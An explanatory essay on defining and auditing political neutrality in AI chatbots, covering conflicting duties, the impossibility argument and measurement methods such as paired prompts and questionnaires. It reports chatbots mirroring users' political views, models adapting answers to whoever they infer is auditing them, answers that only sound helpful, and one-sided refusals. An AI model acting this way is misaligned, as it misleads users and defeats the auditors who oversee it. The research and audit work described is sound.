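| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays for and against abortion limits | Same essays for everyone | Write both equally well | Put both sides in each essay | Write both as commissioned work | Write both without false claims |
| Who won the 2020 election | Same answer for everyone | No mirror image, unless a user wants an essay | Present both claims | Answer, since this is a fact | Joe Biden won |
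| Ranking the presidents | Same list for everyone | Same criteria for both parties | Give several rankings | Report other people's rankings only | No correct list exists |
| A defense of racial segregation | Same response for everyone | Write it, if the chatbot writes the case against | Add the case against | Write it without endorsing or condemning it | Write it without false claims about race |
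| A user who names a party gets a different answer | Violation | No violation if both parties' users get equally good help | Violation if a side disappears | Violation if the chatbot agrees with the user | Violation if the facts change |
| A campaign's own partisan chatbot | No violation if opponents get the same answers | Violation | Violation | Violation | No violation if the facts are right |

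Two of the duties conflict even on a routine request like the abortion essays. Equal help requires two one-sided essays of the same quality. Equal weight, applied to each essay separately, requires the opposing case in both, so neither user gets the essay they wanted. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, both users would generally get their essays, because the model should give balanced answers by default but generally argue for any point on the spectrum when a user asks. In one of its examples, a user requests an essay in favor of limiting city buildings to three stories, and declining because the policy might harm cities counts as a violation.

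If neutrality means accuracy or expressing no opinion, a chatbot can say plainly that Biden won the 2020 election. Giving the main positions equal weight is harder, because many Republican voters told pollsters in 2021 that Biden's victory was illegitimate, which makes that claim a "main position" if positions are judged by how many people hold them. OpenAI instead says its models should give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, but these two criteria conflict here because many people accept the claim despite the weak evidence for it.

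The conflict gets worse if a user asks for an essay arguing that Donald Trump won. Equal help requires an essay as strong as the one for Biden, and nobody can write that essay using only true claims. *When Roles Fail* (2026), a study of language models assigned to advocate positions on political statements, describes a failure in which fact-checking causes a model to abandon its position. This is a defect in a debate exercise, but it may be the right behavior under a duty of accuracy. A company can reduce the conflict by having the model attribute the claims to Trump's supporters, although the essay will then be less persuasive than the one for Biden.

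Ranking presidents is hard for the opposite reason, because no fact settles it. *PoliticsBench* (2026) quotes an instruction that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, published in 2025. When a subjective political question forces a partisan response or a particular format, the model "may ignore those user-imposed restrictions" and take a non-partisan view. A user who demands a bare list might therefore get a discussion of criteria, which favors no opinion but doesn't fulfill the request. Reporting a survey of historians doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose the survey and historians have political views too.

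Taken literally, equal help would require a chatbot that criticizes racial segregation to defend it equally well. Few supporters of neutrality want that, so they need an exception. OpenAI tells its models to take no stance on moral questions such as euthanasia but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It still wants them to write an argument on request that Stalin was a good leader, while mentioning the millions who died under his regime. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) recommends neutrality on "most lawful normative issues", so its exception depends on how "most" and "lawful" are interpreted. In the United States, it is lawful to argue for segregation, although most segregation is itself unlawful.

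When a user names a party, two ideas of equal treatment call for different answers. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls them uniform neutrality, in which everyone gets the same answer, and reflective neutrality, in which the chatbot mirrors each user's leanings. Reflective neutrality treats users alike in that everyone gets a chatbot that agrees with them, but uniform neutrality forbids tailoring answers in this way.

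Chatbots already do some mirroring. *AI Pandering* had language models play users with various political personas who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. These changes in confidence breach both accuracy and equal service, and are harder to defend than a change of tone. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that the effect also occurs in tests for political bias, where models partly adapt their answers to the person they infer is auditing them.

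Some differences in the answers users get are harmless. In a state that limits primaries to party members, a registered Republican and a registered Democrat should get different answers when they ask which primary they can vote in. A workable version of equal service would therefore forbid only differences that the user's politics do not justify.

The campaign's chatbot fails three duties, but few people would object to it if they knew whose it was. OpenAI gives its business customers wide latitude to set a chatbot's viewpoint. In one of its examples, the model should comply when a developer tells it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. For ChatGPT, the rules forbid outside customization that would introduce biases or omissions and undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. The same model can therefore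 have different duties in different products, and a general rule for "AI systems" would not account for this.

No single duty suits all six cases, so a sensible rule has to match duties to types of request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) does this, drawing on interviews with senior experts to set separate standards for factual questions, requests to argue a side, questions with loaded premises, "should" questions and open-ended ones. An answer that meets its standard is judged to have "approximate neutrality". The standards closely follow the editorial norms of government agencies, political institutions and major news organizations, which will reassure people who trust those institutions but not people who think they are biased.

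### Separating accuracy from preference

Accuracy differs from the other duties because it can require lopsided answers. If the evidence favors one side on nine questions out of ten, an accurate chatbot will look partisan to anyone who tallies its answers. President Trump's July 2025 order on federal purchasing calls for both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and David Rozado and Philip Tetlock complain that it does not explain how to reconcile them.

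Rozado studies political bias in AI, and Tetlock is a psychologist known for research on forecasting. Their 2026 article, *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems*, separates viewpoint preference from epistemic integrity. *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, their funding proposal on Manifund, explains the method.

Viewpoint preference (VP) is a model's tendency to describe some people, institutions or opinions more favorably than others, regardless of the facts. Epistemic integrity (EI) combines several skills: testing hypotheses impartially, weighing evidence, representing other people's perspectives, recalling facts and making well-calibrated forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events that they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Rozado and Tetlock then define ideological bias (IB) as:

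IB = VP × (1 − EI)

If a model has a preference of 0.6 and an integrity of 0.5, its bias is 0.3. The whole preference counts as bias when integrity is zero, and none of it does when integrity is perfect, since the formula assumes that a model's preferences are justified if it follows the evidence everywhere.

This works well for factual disputes, but less well for values. Suppose a chatbot gets every fact about abortion right and always favors one side. No evidence can settle how to weigh a pregnant woman's freedom against a fetus's life, so perfect reasoning does not justify the preference, yet the formula gives a bias of zero. A chatbot that tells equally many falsehoods about both parties also scores zero, because its preference is zero. Rozado and Tetlock also report preference and integrity separately, and regulators would learn more from those scores than from the product.

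Their most useful tool is the turnabout test, which keeps the evidence the same and swaps the political cues. An auditor might ask a model to judge the design of a study whose result favors gun control, then an identical study with the opposite result. If the model finds flaws in only one of them, it is applying a double standard, and the auditor can tell this without knowing which policy is better.

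By 2026 the project had run such tests on thirty models. In one set, models judged mathematical proofs, computer code, CVs and other mostly non-political material while the researchers varied the politics of the person behind it. The average tilt toward left-leaning people was modest, and it was smaller in more capable models. In the other set, the evidence had a political setting, such as news articles or data on a policy's effects. The left-leaning tilt was larger, and more capable models showed no comparable improvement. Instructions to ignore political cues or to reason rigorously reduced the tilt but did not remove it.

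A model can also be even-handed but unreliable. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models relay political information in Germany and one other country, and found only limited differences between parties. Most of the failures were in staying faithful to the supplied evidence and handling uncertainty. When the evidence was vague or contradictory, models often answered confidently without mentioning the problem. This would harm all parties' voters about equally, so an audit for political bias could miss it.

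Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that accuracy applies to individual facts in an answer but not to a model's behavior as a whole, just as it doesn't apply to a search engine's ranking. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, adds that a writer can mislead using only true statements, by omitting some facts and cherry-picking others. A duty of accuracy therefore needs to be combined with equal weight, even though the two sometimes conflict.

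Another question is who certifies the facts. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) objects that a single central standard of correct reasoning "assumes a privileged epistemic standpoint". This objection is weak for the 2020 election, because states certified their counts and courts heard the challenges. It is stronger on questions where competent economists disagree, such as whether a minimum-wage increase will reduce employment.

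### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no chatbot can fully achieve it. Their argument, like other versions of it, depends on choices that a chatbot cannot avoid: which topics it covers, which terms it uses, which baseline it measures from, and which views it treats as reasonable. A chatbot does have to make all four choices, but they interfere with some of the five duties more than others.

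#### Topics and facts

Unlike a newspaper's front page, which an editor puts together, a chatbot's topics are mostly chosen by its users, but its answers still give some facts more prominence than others. An explanation of tariffs can begin with prices in shops or with jobs in factories, and that order may influence the reader. Stray makes the same point about objectivity, arguing that nobody can just "present the facts" without some criterion for deciding which facts matter most.

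This is a serious problem for equal weight. It hardly affects equal service, because a chatbot can begin with factory jobs for everyone.

#### Terms

Supporters of a tax on inherited wealth call it an "estate tax", while opponents call it a "death tax". A chatbot can often avoid choosing between such names by using both or by describing the thing in ordinary words, but sometimes no shared description exists. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar, who found that language models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. A company can easily make the two answers match, but it still has to choose an answer, and at least one side may reject it. Some slant in wording will therefore remain, but it doesn't follow that all wordings are equally slanted.

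#### The baseline

Moderate views are political views too, as Fisher and colleagues point out, so a chatbot that always steers toward the middle favors moderates. Justice Kennedy's objection in *Rosenberger* to treating all debates as two-sided leads to the same conclusion. Silence isn't neutral either, because it tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. Even stating a fact can seem like taking a side. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools, and the chatbot replies that they currently get 30 percent, some readers will take that as approval of the figure.

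This rules out defining neutrality as a point on the political spectrum or as silence. Equal help remains a workable definition, because an auditor can compare the two abortion essays with each other without locating the political center. The auditor still needs a way to measure quality and a way to pair requests. Pairing can be awkward because the counterpart to a speech praising the mayor could be a speech attacking the mayor or one praising the challenger.

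#### The range of reasonable views

A chatbot that presents "the main positions" has to leave others out. Fisher and colleagues borrow the idea of reasonable pluralism from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. Where the line is drawn can determine the result of an audit. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reanalyzed a Washington Post test and found that excluding fringe questions reduced Claude's rate of one-sided answers from 9.3 percent to zero.

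Stray would include a position if many people hold it or if it has consequences for many people. He accepts that the decision depends on context. Most answers about geography can ignore the flat-earth theory, but a user who believes it should see its best arguments alongside the better ones for a round earth. He acknowledges that someone could exploit this rule by poisoning a model's training data to make a position look more popular than it is. He thinks auditors could in practice consider only a few groups, perhaps three to five.

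None of the replies removes this problem. Equal weight requires a cutoff, and so does the exception that lets a chatbot refuse to defend segregation. Somebody has to set the cutoff, and people whose views fall outside it will reasonably say that the chatbot is not neutral toward them.

#### Intent, effects and chance

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because outsiders cannot know a decision-maker's true intent and the consequences of an answer are uncertain. The point about intent matters for legislation such as the Texas bill as introduced, although courts routinely infer intent from evidence without requiring certainty.

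Effects on users would be a poor standard for neutrality even if auditors could measure them perfectly. Stray describes an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which discussing politics with several language models made people of all political orientations up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden. A developer could train a model until the shift disappeared, but that model might hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep users from changing their minds. Whether the shift was unfair depends on what the models wrote, which is what all five duties concern.

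A more practical difficulty is that a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary by chance. Stray asked a small Llama model several times whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer leaned toward no, another leaned toward yes, and a third set out arguments on both sides. A model can therefore be neutral on average but biased in a particular conversation. An auditor can account for this by repeating each request many times, but individual users can still get a biased answer.

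### Approximations and comparisons

Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up. They propose eight approximations of neutrality, each with costs:

| Approximation | How it works | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose useful information, and one-sided refusals create bias |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Users get confused, and the information may look like an endorsement |
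| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | A label tells the user that an answer is slanted | The slanted answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The answer does not depend on who asks | Users lose personalization |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's leanings | Users may see fewer opposing views |
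| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings can still influence users |
| Neutrality through diversity | Chatbots with different leanings compete | Users face contradictory answers, and unsafe systems may spread |

They write uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the model, x is the request, and K and L are two sets of information about the user or setting. This means that changing the information should barely change the answer. They also rate the eight approximations for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for the user's control. Uniform neutrality passes on everything except control, and no approximation passes on all five. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements.

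Half of the list permits a slanted chatbot: both kinds of transparency, reflective neutrality, and neutrality through diversity. A campaign could satisfy output transparency by labeling its chatbot. Neutrality through diversity requires a range of viewpoints across the market rather than neutrality in each chatbot, and Fisher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the market was not yet diverse enough, because most models leaned liberal. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* treats a split of chatbots along ideological lines as a danger. Stray objects on more practical grounds that a popular chatbot will face thousands or millions of controversial questions that nobody planned for, so it needs a good default answer.

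His own default is "maximum equal approval". Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view alongside others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate that is equal across sides. Suppose 80 percent of one side and 30 percent of the other approve of answer A, 45 percent of each side approve of answer B, and 20 percent of each approve of answer C. B is the best answer, because A has more approval in total but divides it unequally, and C has equal but lower approval.

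*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) develops a similar definition, which researchers can test by surveying people on their own positions and whether they approve of AI answers. The definition responds to the premise about baselines because its standard comes from people who disagree with each other rather than from a point on the political spectrum. Someone still has to decide which groups to survey.

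Approval can also conflict with accuracy. Stray expects the winning answer to be rigorous if the participants value accuracy, but partisans may value it less when the facts are unwelcome. A vague answer about the 2020 election might win, for example. The wording of his survey question offers some protection, since an answer can describe the doubts about the result fairly and still state that Biden won.

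Neutrality can be used to compare chatbots even if none can fully achieve it, so these methods do more than disguise the impossibility. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". If one chatbot writes both abortion essays well, and another writes one and declines the other, the first provides more equal help, even if both have imperfect vocabularies and no one can find the political center.

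The ranking is straightforward only if one chatbot does at least as well on every duty and better on some, but many real comparisons will be mixed. One chatbot may write a stronger essay claiming that Trump won in 2020, while another corrects the claim and writes a weaker one. The first does better on equal help and the second on accuracy. If a statute requires only "neutrality", the auditor or the court will have to decide which duty matters more for that kind of request.

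## How political slant is measured

Tests of chatbots in 2026 found anything from very little political slant to a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, says the model scored 98.3 percent on a test of equal treatment for left and right. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that a Swedish team tested six models around the country's autumn election and only Grok clearly stood out. Walla's Hebrew-language report *ChatGPT מציג עמדות המזוהות עם השמאל ב-80% מהתשובות* (2026) says the Washington Post found in June that ChatGPT presented left-aligned positions in 80 percent of its answers.

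Anthropic compared a model's answers to opposite requests, the Swedish team compared answers with political parties' positions, and the Post looked at which side's arguments the answers presented. A model that writes equally good essays for both sides on request but leans left on open questions would do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's.

Most tests use one of four methods: political questionnaires, paired prompts, ratings by people from different parties, or large sets of realistic writing requests.

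### Political questionnaires

In the oldest method, researchers give the model a political quiz written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The researchers send the model each statement, convert its replies into numbers and average them. Törnberg and Schimmel scored strong agreement as 2 and strong disagreement as −2, and flipped the sign for statements that express a left-wing view. A positive average therefore puts the model on the right and a negative one on the left.

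Early studies placed ChatGPT on the left in this way. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models often changed their answers when the researchers reworded a statement or stopped forcing them to pick an option, and changed them again when they could write freely. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that a model's measured leaning also varied with the topic, the framing of news and the local context.

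Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether a model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 they gave a 25-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys, and the Political Compass Test to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered the survey questions, so they could calculate which party each model resembled more.

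Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps that a group's answers would have to move along the scale to match the model's. Suppose a question has four ordered options and the model picks the first. If Democrats split 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent across the options, their distance from the model is 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75 steps. If Republicans split 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, their distance is 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 = 2 steps, so the model answered more like a Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel then divided each distance by the largest possible distance, three steps here, to compare questions with different numbers of options.

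All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires when the prompt gave no information about the asker. The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties and put one sentence in front of each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Stated identity of the asker | Share of the 500 questions on which models answered more like Democrats |
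| --- | --- |
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence identifying the asker as a Republican moved every model from the Democratic side to the Republican side. A sentence identifying the asker as a Democrat had a much smaller effect, possibly because the models already answered as if the asker leaned left. On the 30 most divisive questions, Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no identity stated, the models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models nearly always described a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

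The sentence about being a conservative may also act as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but argue that it does not explain all of it, partly because the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. This evidence is fairly weak, because there were only six models and those that start further left have more room to move right. Whatever the cause, a single questionnaire score describes how a model answers one kind of asker, and the same model may score on the opposite side of the political scale with another kind.

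The Political Compass Test also has more right-wing statements than left-wing ones, 36 to 20 by Törnberg and Schimmel's count, so a model that mildly agreed with every statement would score about 0.26 to the right. The models scored well to the left anyway, so this imbalance cannot explain their result. The larger problem with questionnaires is that hardly anyone sends a chatbot a statement and asks it to reply with the letter of an answer choice.

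### Paired prompts

Paired-prompt tests use requests that people might really make. In the version that Anthropic released in November 2025, in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the procedure is:

1. Write pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political sides, such as support for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. They cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence.
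2. Send each request to the model separately and collect one answer.
3. Have another model, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the answers and grade them.
4. Average the grades, counting every pair equally.

The main grade is for even-handedness, meaning that both answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low grade. This standard is close to the duty of equal help. The grader also records how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses.

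Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Anthropic considers these four about equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9 percent of cases, while Grok 4 almost never refused.

For the ranking, Anthropic tested Grok 4, Llama 4 and its own models with their system prompts, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness, so GPT-5's score may not match what ChatGPT's users saw.

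Anthropic has continued to run the test on newer models. Tested without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 3.4 points higher than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Its refusal rate fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The score rose because Mythos 5.1 treated the sides more equally when asked to write funny stories that argue a political position or to convince the user of one.

These scores don't show which side a model favors, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for political slant. A model that scores 95 percent falls short on the equivalent of almost 70 of 1,350 pairs. Its score would be the same whether those failures all disadvantaged conservatives, all disadvantaged liberals or were evenly divided.

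How often a model acknowledges opposing perspectives is also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46 percent of its answers and Llama 4 in 31 percent. A higher rate is better if a user wants an overview, but a user who asked for a one-sided essay may not want the other side's case in it.

#### OpenAI's five versions of a question

OpenAI had published a related test a month earlier in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly worded question from each of the liberal and conservative sides, and an emotionally charged question from each side. On immigration, the charged liberal question contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded".

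The grader, GPT-5 in its thinking mode, scores each answer individually from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's view with charged language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that and several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political request without a valid reason

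Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even those did not score zero.

The liberal and conservative questions differ in more than political slant, which weakens comparisons between them. On immigration, the mildly liberal question asks why conservatives oppose immigrants arriving at the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. Because the first is about people's motives and the second is about a policy's effects, a difference between the two answers might have nothing to do with the questions' slant.

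OpenAI's test measures how well the models follow the company's own idea of objectivity. A refusal counts as bias only if OpenAI's Model Spec does not justify it, and the reference answers follow the same document. The test is useful to OpenAI, but a regulator with a different idea of objectivity would need to change the grading instructions.

### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans rate the slant of the answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The raters compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written which. The team collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people, or about 18 each, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

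On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans and Democrats agreed on this overall pattern, so it probably doesn't just reflect one party's suspicion of technology companies. People rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When the researchers added a simple instruction to be neutral, people saw less slant, and the change was largest among Republicans.

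Anthropic's test six months later ranked Google's and OpenAI's models in the same order, although the model versions differed. The ranking is more credible because two methods with different kinds of graders produced it.

Ratings by people are good evidence of whether the public will trust a chatbot, but like Stray's approval surveys, they cannot distinguish a model's political slant from facts that one side dislikes. They also take time to collect, and companies have since replaced most of the models in the 2025 study.

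### Large sets of realistic requests

A user who asks a chatbot for a social media post about school funding may receive a slanted one even without asking for an opinion. To find such slant, researchers generate thousands of ordinary writing requests and look for patterns in the chatbot's responses.

The Swedish study began with 107 political issues, such as whether the state should take over schools and whether to cut taxes. The researchers combined these with 77 writing tasks, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, and gave them to Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Mistral. This produced just over 148,000 texts, or three for each combination of issue, task and model. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral toward the proposal, then compared the results with Swedish parties' positions in the election campaign.

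No party was a clear favorite. The models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT mostly wrote neutral, balanced texts. Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender.

These findings don't contradict the American studies that place the same companies' models on the left, because the result of comparing models with parties always depends on which parties the researcher uses. On taxes and healthcare, for example, the middle of Swedish politics is to the left of the middle of American politics, so the same text could be centrist in Sweden and left-leaning in the United States.

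IssueBench, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2025, applies a similar design in English on a larger scale. They took about 3,900 templates for writing requests from real chatbot conversations and combined them with 212 issues, each worded neutrally, favorably and unfavorably, to make about 2.5 million prompts. The models they tested had similar slants. On a subset of the issues, the models' slants matched the opinions of Democratic voters more closely than those of Republican voters.

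#### Testing the product that people use

Most researchers access a model through the developer's programming interface, which bypasses much of the consumer product. In ChatGPT, that product includes the company's own instructions, web search and a memory of earlier conversations. Princeton researchers therefore tested ChatGPT inside people's own accounts in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026).

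One study recruited 160 users in Iowa, Maine, Michigan, Ohio and Texas. Software in each user's browser asked ChatGPT about the Senate candidates, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. It asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats show how much ChatGPT's answers vary under the same setting. If answers with and without memory differ by more than that, the extra difference comes from the memory.

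Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans). Memory added about 0.1 points to the typical difference between answers and, on average, moved them slightly toward the user's party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with its memory on.

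These preliminary results show a small average effect, but some individual answers changed greatly. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on got one rated −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate. Tests through the programming interface would miss this effect because they have no user history to draw on.

OpenAI has access to users' conversations, which outside researchers don't. It applied its bias test to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is so low partly because most of the responses in the total, such as recipes and computer code, have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 10 percent of the political ones. That is still far below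 the Post's 80 percent, but the Post counted answers that presented left-aligned positions, while OpenAI counted violations of its own rules.

### Who grades the answers

Anthropic's test produces 2,700 answers for each model. Grading them by hand would take weeks, so most testers now use a model to grade answers.

Anthropic checked its grader against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92 percent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 agreed 94 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. Because most pairs in the test are even-handed, graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each approved a random 90 percent of pairs would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The models clearly exceeded that rate, but the human graders exceeded it only slightly.

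As graders, Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a check on 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed although one of them only sounded helpful and did not do what the user had asked. Polite evasion is an easy way for a chatbot to treat one side worse, so a grader that overlooks it will miss an important form of slant.

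Two graders can also agree and both be wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, so those used as graders may share a slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. A grader that made these errors would exaggerate a chatbot's slant to the left and overlook a slant to the far right. But a grader could also make the opposite error and accept left-leaning answers as balanced because it shares their slant. To find out which error is larger, a tester has to compare the grader's ratings with those of people from both parties.

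A good study design can cancel some of the error. In the Princeton study, the graders saw all four answers to a question in random order and did not know which ones used memory. A grader that placed every answer half a point too far left would do so with and without memory, so the error would disappear when the researchers subtracted one score from the other. Such an error would not affect the finding that memory changes the answers, but it would affect a measurement of whether ChatGPT leans left overall, because that depends on which point the grader treats as neutral.

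#### Companies that test their own products

OpenAI wrote the questions, set the standard, used one of its own models to grade its models, and published the result. Anthropic also used its own model as the grader, but it tested competitors' models as well as its own and released the questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. Two competitors' models scored slightly higher than Claude, so Anthropic probably did not rig the test in any simple way.

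A company can still favor itself by testing for the qualities it has trained into its models. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded its models in training for traits such as discussing politics objectively and explaining different perspectives, and Claude's system prompt contains similar instructions. A high score shows that Anthropic largely achieved its aims. A competitor's model designed to give short, direct answers might score worse on opposing perspectives without favoring either party.

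Releasing a test also risks exposing models to its questions during training. Anthropic's questions have been online since November 2025, and Mythos 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026, so its training text may have included them. An independent auditor could avoid this by writing new pairs for each audit and publishing them afterward.

### A worked example with 200 pairs

An auditor could send a chatbot left-wing and right-wing versions of 200 requests and record only whether it helps with each.

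| | Helps with the right-wing version | Declines the right-wing version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps with the left-wing version** | 176 | 14 |
| **Declines the left-wing version** | 4 | 6 |

The chatbot treats both versions alike in 182 pairs, or 91 percent. But it declines 20 right-wing requests and 10 left-wing ones, and the auditor wants to know whether chance could explain the difference.

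McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 18 pairs in which the chatbot helped one side and not the other. If the chatbot has no tendency to favor either side, each of these pairs is like a coin toss. The probability of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 4,048 / 262,144, or about 1.5 percent. The auditor doubles this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.03, below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If the 18 pairs had split nine to nine, the chatbot would still have treated 91 percent of pairs alike, but p would be 1.

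The auditor then reads the refusals. In 14 pairs, the chatbot declined only the right-wing request, and eight of those requests fall under one of the company's safety rules, such as a ban on harassing named people. In four pairs, it declined only the left-wing request, and none of those requests fall under a safety rule. If the auditor sets the eight pairs aside, six remain against four. The probability of four or fewer heads in ten tosses is 386 / 1,024, which, doubled for a two-sided test, gives a p-value of about 0.75, so the evidence of slant disappears.

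However, a p-value of 0.75 does not prove that the chatbot is neutral. With only ten such pairs left, p would fall below 0.05 only if the split were at least nine to one. The auditor would need many more pairs to detect a moderate slant.

The result also depends heavily on how the auditor classifies a few refusals. Setting aside two of the 14 leaves 12 against four, and p rises to about 0.08. Someone who wanted to clear the chatbot, or to condemn it, might only have to reclassify two borderline cases. The auditor should write down what counts as a safety refusal before seeing any results, and have people from both parties apply the definition. These steps don't settle whether the safety rule itself is fair.

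The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If ten of the 14 one-sided refusals concern the same topic, a single cause probably produced all ten, and the evidence is weaker than p = 0.03 suggests. This also matters for real tests such as Anthropic's, which averages nine pairs per topic.

### What a score can show about intent

The Texas definition required an "intentional limitation". The first result in the example (p = 0.03) suggests that something other than chance caused the chatbot to decline more right-wing requests, but it does not show whether the cause was an instruction, a filter or the raters' preferences.

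A large imbalance does not prove that the developer intended it. Llama 4's score of 66 percent shows that it often treated the two sides of a pair unequally, but is not evidence that Meta wanted this.

A chatbot can score high overall even if its developer has deliberately biased it on one subject. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to refuse to write speeches for one Senate candidate, and a test with 1,350 pairs across 150 topics includes only one pair about that candidate. The instruction would lower the overall score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An investigator who suspects such an instruction should write many requests about that candidate and the opponent.

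Rerunning a test with one component switched off can narrow down the cause of a slant. Anthropic reports results with and without the system prompt, and the Princeton researchers isolated the effect of memory in the same way. An auditor can't switch off human ratings, because training on them has changed the model itself. The auditor would need a copy of the model from before that stage of training, which usually only the developer has.

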